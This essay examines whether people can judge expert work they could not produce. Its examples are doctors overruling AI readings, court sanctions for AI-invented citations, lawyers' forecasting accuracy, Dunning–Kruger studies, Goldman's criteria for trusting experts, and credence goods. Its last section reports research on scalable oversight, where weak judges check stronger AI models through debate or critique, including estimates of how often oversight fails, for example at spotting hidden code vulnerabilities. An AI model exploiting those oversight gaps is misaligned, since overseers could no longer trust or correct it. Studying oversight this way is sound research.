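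Doctors sometimes give too little weight to good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI read chest X-rays more accurately, by one measure, than 78 percent of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with its help, because they discounted its readings.

Doctors' corrections become riskier as an AI improves. Suppose doctors overrule 5 percent of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, they spoil 4.5 answers in every 100 and must fix 4.5 of the 10 wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. At 95 percent, they must fix 4.75 of the 5 wrong ones. At 99 percent, they spoil about 5 answers and have only one to fix, so their corrections lower accuracy however skilled they are at finding errors. To improve accuracy, they would have to overrule the AI much less often.

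This is a serious objection to having a doctor approve every answer, but it treats all errors as equal. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of a kidney stone can order an ultrasound without settling on another diagnosis. Most men like this one wouldn't need the ultrasound, but it would save some of the others. Ordering it would look like bad judgment if we only counted how often the doctor's suspicion was right.

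The evidence also comes mostly from written cases and simulated patients. In a written case, somebody has already gathered the findings and chosen which to include. The scoring may also favor AI, because *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* notes that rubrics that penalize omissions reward long, checklist-like answers. But epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that newer models have already replaced those in the studies, so the evidence may understate what AI can now do. It also reports that Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI still work best together. One of the four runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

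To find out where AI should work alone, researchers need to know what happened to patients. A Swedish breast screening trial tracked this in 105,934 women, comparing AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Some cancers appeared before the next screening, including those that readers had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' judgment added anything.

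Hospital records can provide some of the missing evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and patient deaths did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully.

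Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI did not report. In 54 percent of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong to overrule the AI, or the patient may have had a clot that treatment dissolved. To find out which, the hospital would need an independent expert to review the original scans without knowing what the radiologist or the AI had concluded.

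## Law: checking a citation and judging a strategy

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a court case a lawyer cites exists. But even after the verdict, it may remain unclear whether the lawyer was right to go to trial instead of settling. Much of a lawyer's other work falls between these two in how hard it is to check.

Suppose a landlord tries to evict a tenant for paying late, and an AI drafts the tenant's brief. The brief cites a 2019 appeal decision that supposedly bars landlords from evicting over late rent once they have accepted it late three times. A clerk can search a database to confirm the decision exists. Someone then has to read it, and a careful reader with no legal training might notice that the court relied on an email in which the landlord agreed to late payment. Judging whether the tenant's argument works without such an email takes legal training, because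 the answer depends on what other courts have decided.

Even if the argument is sound, the tenant might do better to offer to leave in return for three months' free rent. Making that choice is part of *strategy*, along with deciding which claims to bring and which witnesses to call.

### Court decisions that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such errors, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the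 judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The database listed 1,455 decisions on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. That is an increase of about five a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate database in Canada had 284 decisions by November 4.

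These counts don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. They also leave out every invented case that no court noticed.

Some courts have become much stricter. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It added that a prompt admission might have led to a lighter penalty. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But most penalties are mild. Vaquill puts the median payment in cases involving US lawyers at $3,000, and only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction.

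Judges make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law it was blocking and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to write the order. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

### Why lawyers skip a check that takes two minutes

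In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He filed two more documents with invented cases after the problem was discovered. In February 2026 the court entered judgment against his client without a trial.

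Looking up a case is quick, but lawyers also have a duty to read the cases they cite. If a lookup takes two minutes and a proper reading takes 20, a brief that cites 60 cases requires two hours of lookups and 20 hours of reading. A lawyer who uses AI to avoid the reading may skip the lookups as well, since lawyers normally do both together.

Lawyers may also trust tools made for their profession. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though the tools retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but in April 2026 an appeals court criticized a lawyer who had used one of these professional tools.

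When several people handle a document, each may assume that someone else has checked it. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes a senior prosecutor in England who decided in April to continue prosecuting a boy. Her written record cited a nonexistent case three times, and the chief prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error in October, after the prosecution service gave them the record. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome.

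Courts have an independent check that hospitals lack, because opposing lawyers want to find mistakes. This check disappears when one side doesn't turn up. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that defendants respond to only 6 percent of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Court staff have about four minutes to check each request for judgment against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that creditors had won by default. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent, the amount should have been lower.

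Looking up a citation also doesn't show an opponent that the brief misdescribes a real case. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53 percent were invented cases, 26 percent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. Misdescriptions are probably undercounted, because finding one takes careful reading. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's committee on AI. When he learned that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases.

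Invented citations are weak evidence that lawyers are losing skills, since looking up a case takes almost no skill. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the senior British judge Lord Sales thinks the greater long-term danger is that people will lose the ability to recognize a machine's errors. That loss would matter most when the machine misreads a case or makes an unsound argument.

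### Turning down a settlement and losing

Suppose a small company is suing a supplier for $200,000, and the supplier offers $70,000 to settle. The company's lawyer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning the full amount and a 40 percent chance of winning nothing. A trial would cost the company $30,000, which it could not recover even if it won.

| Choice | Chance | What the company ends up with |
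|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | Certain | $70,000 |
| Go to trial and win | 60% | $170,000 |
| Go to trial and lose | 40% | −$30,000 |

On average, going to trial brings 0.6 × $200,000 − $30,000, or $90,000. That is $20,000 more than the offer, so the lawyer advises the company to refuse it. The company loses at trial and ends up $100,000 worse off than if it had settled.

Even if the lawyer's estimate was right, four in ten companies that followed this advice would lose, so the loss alone doesn't show that the advice was bad, though the owner may well conclude that it was. The advice was bad only if the true chance of winning was below 50 percent, the point at which a trial is worth $70,000 on average.

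One loss reveals little about that chance. Suppose an observer thought before the trial that the true chance was equally likely to be 60 percent or 40 percent. A loss is 1.5 times as likely if the chance was 40 percent, so the observer should lower the probability that the lawyer was right from 50 percent to 40 percent.

When a lawyer gives cases a 60 percent chance of success, an observer who accepts a 5 percent risk of error would need about 65 trials to tell whether such cases succeed 60 percent of the time or only 40 percent. Telling 60 percent from 50 percent would take about 265 trials. Few lawyers try that many cases in a career, let alone that many similar ones.

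If the company had accepted the offer, there would have been no verdict, and nobody could have known how a trial would have ended. A verdict also reflects many decisions at once. When a company loses after its lawyer called a nervous witness, the witness may be the reason it lost, or the jury may never have believed its story. As with a missed diagnosis, the mistake may also be that nobody thought to make a particular argument.

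Averages also leave out what the client wants. If losing $30,000 would bankrupt the company, its owner could sensibly take the $70,000 even knowing that a trial was worth more on average. A reviewer who knows only the odds and the amounts can't tell whether the lawyer gave this client good advice.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

One result is weak evidence of a lawyer's judgment, but hundreds can show whether lawyers' estimates are accurate as a group. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial in six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers interviewed the lawyers again and compared the outcomes of 481 cases with the original goals.

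| Lawyer's side | Average estimate | Reached the goal | Said they had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff (civil) | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Defendant (civil) | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Defendant (criminal) | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |

The lawyers' estimates predicted their results only weakly. The 65 lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45 percent or less estimated it at 27 percent on average, but about 48 percent of them succeeded. Highly confident civil lawyers estimated their chances at 81 percent on average, and 63 percent succeeded. An error of this size could easily lead to the wrong advice in the invented settlement.

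Experience made no clear difference to accuracy. Lawyers with up to ten years in practice estimated their chances at 65 percent and succeeded 57 percent of the time. Those with more than ten years estimated 63 percent and succeeded 55 percent of the time. Asking some of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail, before they gave an estimate, did not make them more accurate either.

The final column of the table suggests why lawyers might not learn from their results. The researchers did not remind the lawyers of their original goals, and more said they had succeeded than actually had. Of the 208 who fell short, two-thirds said they were somewhat or very pleased. Some may have had good reason, if the facts turned out worse than expected. But a lawyer who misremembers the goal can't use the result to correct the next estimate.

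Spamann (2024) cites the study as evidence that lawyers are biased toward their own side. Another explanation is that clients choose lawyers who sound optimistic. Suppose three lawyers assess the same case. One is too optimistic, one is accurate and one is too pessimistic, and the client hires the most optimistic. The lawyers who get cases would then be overconfident, even if lawyers in general were not.

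The study also lost many of the 859 lawyers who gave estimates, because 331 had their trials postponed until after it ended and others dropped out. Lawyers with slower cases may have been more or less accurate than those who remained, though the losses don't explain why the remaining lawyers were overconfident. The postponements also show how slowly feedback can arrive, even when lawyers expect a trial within a year.

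### Offers that turned out better than the verdict

In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. They compared each party's result with the other side's last settlement proposal, and counted a "decision error" if the party did no better than it would have done by accepting.

Plaintiffs made such an error in 61.2 percent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did so in only 24.3 percent, but their errors cost $1.14 million on average. According to *Luck*, an article by a trial lawyer on Mediate.com, judges and mediators often cite the finding to persuade people to settle.

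But a plaintiff can be right to refuse an offer even when it will probably lose. If the company in the invented example had a 40 percent chance of winning $300,000 at trial, it would again get $90,000 on average after paying $30,000 in costs. Refusing $70,000 would still be the better choice, even though six in ten such companies would lose.

Kiser and colleagues' figures suggest that something like this happened. Across all the cases, the average award works out to about $536,000, while defendants' last offers averaged about $112,000. So plaintiffs as a group got far more than they would have by accepting those offers. Defendants as a group also gained by going to trial, because plaintiffs' last demands averaged about $667,000. A few very large awards raise the average, and legal costs would reduce the gains on both sides, but the 61.2 percent figure doesn't show that most of the plaintiffs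 decided badly.

Medical malpractice is the clearest example. Plaintiffs in these cases made a "decision error" 81 percent of the time, yet the average award was $234,800 and the average offer $31,280. The definition inflates the error rate because Kiser and colleagues recorded an offer of zero when a defendant offered nothing, so a plaintiff who then lost counted as having made an error. That plaintiff wasted the cost of a trial but did not turn down any money.

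Kiser and colleagues say that an error in their sense does not imply negligence. They could not study cases that settled, because those cases have no verdict to compare with the settlement. Some people also go to trial for reasons other than money. Trueman, a mediator, reports that a number of lawyers whose decisions count as errors by this measure would try the same cases again because they define success differently.

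### Can experienced lawyers judge strategy?

A judgment skill is supposed to let people tell good work from bad. The evidence that it does so in legal strategy is weak. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found no benefit from years in practice. Kiser and colleagues found that the type of case, but not the lawyers' experience, predicted decision errors, although their measure is so crude that it might miss a real benefit from experience.

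Forecasting a verdict is also a poor fit for Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, because feedback is slow and depends heavily on chance. Lawyers who see many similar cases may do better. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe a 1990 Dutch study in which specialized criminal lawyers predicted more accurately than general practitioners. Kiser and colleagues examined 369 cases in which a trained mediator acted as one side's lawyer. Neither side made a decision error in 21.1 percent of them, compared with 14.5 percent in the main study. But these cases came from a longer period, and lawyers who become mediators may attract different clients.

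These studies mostly test one part of strategy, predicting a result. Lawyers may be better at other parts, such as choosing a witness or recognizing a weak claim. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study included no predictions by laypeople, so it can't show that legal training is useless for forecasting.

Lawyers can also recognize some bad strategies without forecasting the outcome. If a statute caps the company's claim at $50,000, refusing a $70,000 settlement offer is a mistake whatever the chance of winning. Bringing a claim after the legal deadline is also a mistake. A reviewer needs to know the cap or the deadline, but could find these mistakes without being able to plan the whole case. This supports the weak claim over the strong one.

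Two reasonable strategies are harder to compare. One experienced lawyer might refuse the $70,000 and another accept it, and the verdict would not show who was right. If a company replaced both lawyers with an AI, it might never find out whether the AI's advice was slightly worse or slightly better.

A second opinion can still help. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a program in Northern California in which a neutral lawyer assessed each case early, and lawyers reported changing their own assessments as a result. The new assessments weren't necessarily more accurate, and a better test would compare the original and revised assessments with the cases' outcomes.

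### What trials of AI in legal work have graded

Researchers have avoided this difficulty by testing AI on work they can grade straight away. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomized trial. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

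Newer models helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, 127 law students each completed six assignments: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal research tool. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

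The assignments, which included a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, were meant to represent a junior lawyer's work. The researchers graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Analyzing a complaint can involve strategic thinking, but none of these scores measures whether a client should have settled or brought a different claim.

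Worledge and colleagues tested work with clearer answers by having 66 law students check debt cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued within four years of the last payment. Students who saw an AI's recommendations, with links to the relevant passages in the case files, were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. Trained research assistants determined the correct answers, with three independently reviewing each case. The study did not test strategy, since the students only had to decide whether the files met each requirement.

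The gains were largest where students had to search through many documents. This is evidence that AI can help people check legal work when it shows them where to look. The students had more time than court staff do, so the effect in a busy court might differ.

Lawyers seem reluctant to use AI for strategy. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in US public defense. The interviewees thought AI had the most potential for reviewing evidence and was least suited to courtroom work and defense strategy. These are opinions rather than test results, and current models might do better at strategy than the interviewees expected. Researchers could test this by giving an AI and a group of lawyers the same files from several hundred cases, asking both to estimate the outcomes before trial, and comparing their estimates with the actual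 results.

### How junior lawyers learn judgment

Junior lawyers have traditionally spent much of their time on research, memos and document review. If AI does this work, they might never learn to recognize a bad argument. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a 2026 trial that offers some evidence against this. About 100 law students combined legal materials, applied the rules to a problem and revised their analysis. Those who used AI early on did better later, even when they no longer had it.

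Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that the AI had helped students understand the legal framework and the relevant authorities (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, people who had practiced with AI did worse without it. One possible reason is that the law students used AI to understand the materials and then had to apply the rules themselves, while many of the people practicing mathematics asked for answers.

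The trial tested students' legal reasoning, so it can't show how they would advise a client on a settlement ten years later, or what a lawyer would miss after years of letting AI read the cases. There is little direct evidence on either question.

The older studies suggest that traditional training did not teach lawyers to forecast especially well. If ten more years of practice did little to make their estimates more accurate, handing routine work to AI may weaken this skill less than people fear. It may do more harm to their ability to read a decision closely and see where an argument fails, because junior lawyers can get quick corrections on that from a senior colleague.

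Firms could also give junior lawyers better feedback on strategy. Each lawyer could write down the chance of winning and a fair settlement before seeing a partner's or an AI's view, and a clerk could later compare these written estimates with the results. If 20 junior lawyers each made estimates for ten cases a year, the firm would have 200 estimates to check as those cases ended. That would be enough to reveal serious overconfidence in the group, but not to judge each lawyer individually.

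## Whether people can judge work they could not have done

A clerk who couldn't predict a single case can still compare a lawyer's predictions with the verdicts. So some kinds of assessment don't require the ability to do the work. That ability may still be necessary when a person judges one brief, diagnosis or program and has nothing to compare it with. The best-known evidence that it is necessary comes from students who took tests of grammar and logic.

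### Marking a grammar test without the answers

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that doing well in a field often takes the same skills as recognizing good work in it. For example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and won't notice when others do.

Eighty-four Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters returned. Each looked over five other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers were right on each.

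| | Bottom quarter (17 students) | Top quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Own score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average error in marking each test | 3.5 questions | 1.8 questions |
| Correlation between their marks and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The weaker students marked about half as accurately, but their marks were still somewhat related to the true scores. They also had some of the skill, since they averaged 9.2 points and guessing among five options would have earned about 4. The result fits the weak claim, that assessment draws on some of the same knowledge as production, at least as well as it fits the strong one. Marking a multiple-choice test without an answer key also means working out the answers again, so the task's design made judging and producing nearly the same.

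In another study, Kruger and Dunning tested whether teaching people a skill also teaches them to see their mistakes. Students saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 7 could. The bottom quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 problems out of 10 but thought they had solved 5.5.

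Half the students then spent about ten minutes on a lesson in this kind of logic, and everyone marked which of their own answers they thought were right. Students in the bottom quarter judged 9.3 of their 10 answers correctly if they had taken the lesson and 3.5 if they had not. This is good evidence that a little knowledge can expose a mistake. But almost all of these students' answers were wrong, so a student who marked every answer wrong would have scored about 9.7. The study can't show how well they would have sorted a mixture of right and wrong answers. It also can't separate the ability to judge answers from the ability to produce them, because the lesson taught both.

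Kruger and Dunning limited their argument to fields such as grammar, where knowing the rules is most of what it takes to do the work. Their exceptions were basketball coaches who understand a game they can't play well and art appraisers who can evaluate calligraphy but lack the steady hand to produce it.

### What survives the statistical criticism

The paper became famous for a different finding, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Students who scored around the 12th percentile put themselves, on average, at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skill to see how badly they had done. Critics have replied that the same pattern can appear even if weak and strong students judge their own performance equally well.

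*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge. The bottom quarter scored about 35 percent and the top quarter about 55 percent, but both rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the score from the rating makes the bottom quarter look much more overconfident, even though the two groups gave roughly the same rating. When the visitors instead said how certain they were of each answer, those who knew least were considerably less certain.

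The limits of the scale can have a similar effect. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has far more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, built a model with these limits and no psychological factors. It closely fitted the grades that 665 economics students in Moscow had predicted for themselves. This shows that the pattern needs no psychological explanation, but it doesn't rule one out.

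In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) measured insight more directly by having 151 students and graduates solve 90 visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. Poor performers were less confident than good performers, contrary to the stereotype of the ignorant braggart, but their confidence was a worse guide to which of their answers were right. Skill at the puzzles correlated at 0.67 with skill at telling right answers from wrong ones.

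Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, after repeating the grammar and logic tests, each with about 3,500 people. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In one, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer is right. In the other, which fitted better, people with higher scores are less likely to do so. For grammar, the estimated chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45 percent for someone with no right answers to 35 percent for someone with a perfect score. Jansen and colleagues inferred these figures from people's guesses about their total scores.

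The claim that incompetent people are especially overconfident has not held up well, but people who are worse at a task do seem to be worse at telling which answers are right. McIntosh and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because a person who doesn't know enough to find the right answer usually won't know enough to recognize it without some other feedback. Most of this research concerns people's judgments of their own answers. The evidence on judging other people's work comes mainly from the 36 students who marked grammar tests.

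### Learning to judge without learning to produce

In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc argues that judging and producing are separate skills. A good editor can explain what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. On this view, students can learn to judge work by producing it, but they could also learn by judging an AI's work and having someone correct their mistakes.

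An editor is a better example than a football coach of someone who can judge work they could not have done, because the editor's limitation isn't physical. But the proposal depends on corrections from somebody who knows which of the AI's outputs are bad, and if no independent check exists, that person must already be able to judge them. Students could learn this way from a teacher, but a whole profession could not do so indefinitely without people who had learned some other way.

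The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans studied people who learn a field mainly by talking to its practitioners. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss it fluently without being able to do the work. They argue that science already relies on interactional expertise. Managers of large laboratories, for instance, have to choose between proposals from specialists whose experiments they could not perform themselves.

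Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent about 30 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. He had never built a detector and could not do the physicists' calculations. In an experiment reported in 2006, a specialist in the field wrote seven questions, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. One question described a wave that would make a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular, and asked whether a detector with two arms could measure it. Nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

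This is good evidence that someone can understand a science in some depth without practicing it. It is weaker evidence that they can assess work in it, because Collins had to answer questions rather than find faults in other people's answers. A closer test would have given him and several physicists the same papers, some with known errors, and counted how many of the errors each person found. His route was also slower than training as a physicist, which can take about ten years. He learned from people who could do the work, so his expertise depended on theirs.

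Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, see a similar dependence in offices where people supervise AI on work they could not do themselves. They think such supervision can become a form of expertise, but warn that AI may remove the junior jobs where people have traditionally acquired the judgment that supervision requires. They rely on a theory of how people acquire skills and on case studies, which don't show how much judgment a supervisor would lack without that experience.

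Employers may also underestimate how demanding checking is. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, describes translators whose job changed from translating to correcting machine drafts. Clients paid less for corrections, although repairing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch. If checking pays badly, people who do it well have a reason to leave.

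### A layperson facing two experts

A homeowner finds a crack in a wall. One engineer calls it harmless, and another thinks the foundation is sinking. The homeowner can't settle the question by studying the wall, but may be able to work out which engineer to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that when experts disagree, people can either judge the question themselves or decide which expert to trust, and it describes the first option as very unpromising because experts have such an advantage.

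The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* whether laypeople can have good reason to trust one expert over another, and he listed five kinds of evidence they might use.

| Evidence | Why it might help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One may answer every objection while the other can't | A polished speaker may win while being wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people are less likely to make the same mistake | They may all have copied the same source |
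| Credentials and ratings | People who know the field have tested the expert | The layperson has to trust the people who gave them |
| Interests and biases | An expert with something to gain may shade the truth | Both may have something to gain, or the whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | Past answers turned out right or wrong | Often nobody has the record |

The homeowner may not understand the engineers' arguments about soil and foundations. But if the second engineer answers every point the first raises, and the first has no reply, that is some evidence that the second knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the homeowner is judging the engineer rather than the argument. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since debaters and coached witnesses can learn to give them.

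The value of agreement among experts depends on how they reached their opinions. For example, suppose each engineer reports a sinking foundation in 80 percent of houses that have one and in 20 percent of houses that don't. If the homeowner thought the two possibilities equally likely, one such report raises the probability of a sinking foundation to 80 percent. A second engineer who inspects the house independently and agrees raises it to 94 percent. If the second engineer only repeats the first one's opinion, the probability stays at 80 percent, no matter how many other engineers do the same.

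Goldman shows that this holds even when the second expert does not always follow the first. In his notation, X and Y are the experts and H is the claim they both believe. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

When X believes a claim, H, Y is more likely to believe it too if H is true than if H is false.

Y must therefore be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees with X 40 percent of the time in both cases, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. Laypeople rarely know enough about how experts form their opinions to tell whether this condition is met. Goldman thinks laypeople may reasonably presume that scientists, who have reason to criticize one another, are somewhat independent, but not that the larger group is always more reliable.

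Credentials have a similar limitation, because they mostly show that established experts agree with what the newcomer has learned. An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But a bias doesn't make an expert wrong, and a builder who would profit from repairing the foundation might still be right that it is sinking.

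Goldman considers track records potentially the best of the five. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something. The same applies to a mechanic whose repaired cars start. The layperson can then give some credit to people these experts have trained or recommended.

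A juror listening to two expert witnesses usually has no way to look up their track records. In some fields no track record exists, because nobody ever finds out who was right. Goldman concludes that the layperson's position is often daunting but not hopeless.

### Judging a chess engine by its results

Chess is close to an ideal case for judging skill by track record. Games have a clear result, players can play hundreds of them, and a spectator who knows only the rules can recognize checkmate. Suppose a program plays 20 games against a grandmaster, with no draws, and wins 18. If the two were equally good, the program would do at least that well only about once in 5,000 such matches. The spectator can be confident that the program is the better player without being able to explain any of its moves.

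Any spectator can read the final score of a chess match, but even much better players have misjudged single positions. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion and strongest human player, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov resigned the second game believing he was lost, but analysts soon found that he could have forced a draw.

Chess ratings turn such results into a measure of strength. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 percent of the available points. Calculating a rating takes only a list of opponents and results, so an official who can barely play can rank grandmasters correctly.

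In chess, the strong claim is therefore false when players are judged by their records. It is closer to the truth for a single move, unless the move quickly wins or loses the game. A beginner who wants to know whether move 23 was a mistake has to ask a strong player or another engine. Most professional work also gives less information than a chess tournament. A lawyer, for example, can't argue the same case 20 times.

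### Services that buyers cannot judge after using them

Buyers of credence goods learn little even from the result. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with the removal of an appendix as one example. The operation is necessary if the appendix is diseased, but the patient feels the same afterward either way.

The problem arises when the seller also decides what the buyer needs. A mechanic can replace a part that still works, do a cheap repair that won't last, or charge for work that nobody did. The driver will eventually notice a repair that fails, but may never learn that a repair was unnecessary, because the car runs well afterward.

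Licensing tries to protect customers who can't judge the work by limiting who may sell the service. It can keep out people with no training, but a mechanic's license is little evidence that the mechanic replaced the right part on a particular job. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing found that most research had not shown it to improve quality or safety, though the report noted that quality is hard to measure.

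Liability lets buyers recover money when the work was bad, which gives sellers a reason to do it properly. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared liability with other remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved the results. Neither letting buyers see which treatment they had received nor letting sellers build a reputation helped much. Outside the laboratory, buyers have to notice that something went wrong before they can sue, and then experts have to persuade a court. Liability therefore works better against botched repairs than against unnecessary ones.

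A second opinion can expose unnecessary work before anyone does it, particularly if the second expert won't be paid for the treatment. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. A second visit elsewhere could tell a patient a lot about such a recommendation, but if the two dentists disagree, the patient, like Goldman's layperson, has to choose between them without the expertise to judge who is right.

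These remedies leave the judging to examiners, expert witnesses and other professionals, who still need the skill, rather than teaching it to buyers. In the dental study, too, the researchers could count unnecessary recommendations only because other dentists had established that the patient was healthy. If a profession gave all its work to AI and its members lost the skill, buyers would lose the people who now check the work for them.

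### Weaker judges and stronger AI models

AI might replace some of those people. In a *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model, chooses between them. In a *critique*, a model points out possible faults in a piece of work and the judge decides whether they are real. Both methods rely on the possibility that a fault is easier to recognize once someone has pointed it out, just as a doctor may overlook a diagnosis until somebody names it.

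*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well such methods work as the gap between the overseer and the stronger model grows. The researchers had models of different strengths play games that represent parts of the problem, and rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one used for chess. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and 10.0 percent in a game about finding a hidden security hole in code. The rates fell further as the stronger model improved. These estimates come from fitted curves and may not carry over to real work. They suggest, though, that a method can help without closing a large gap in ability.

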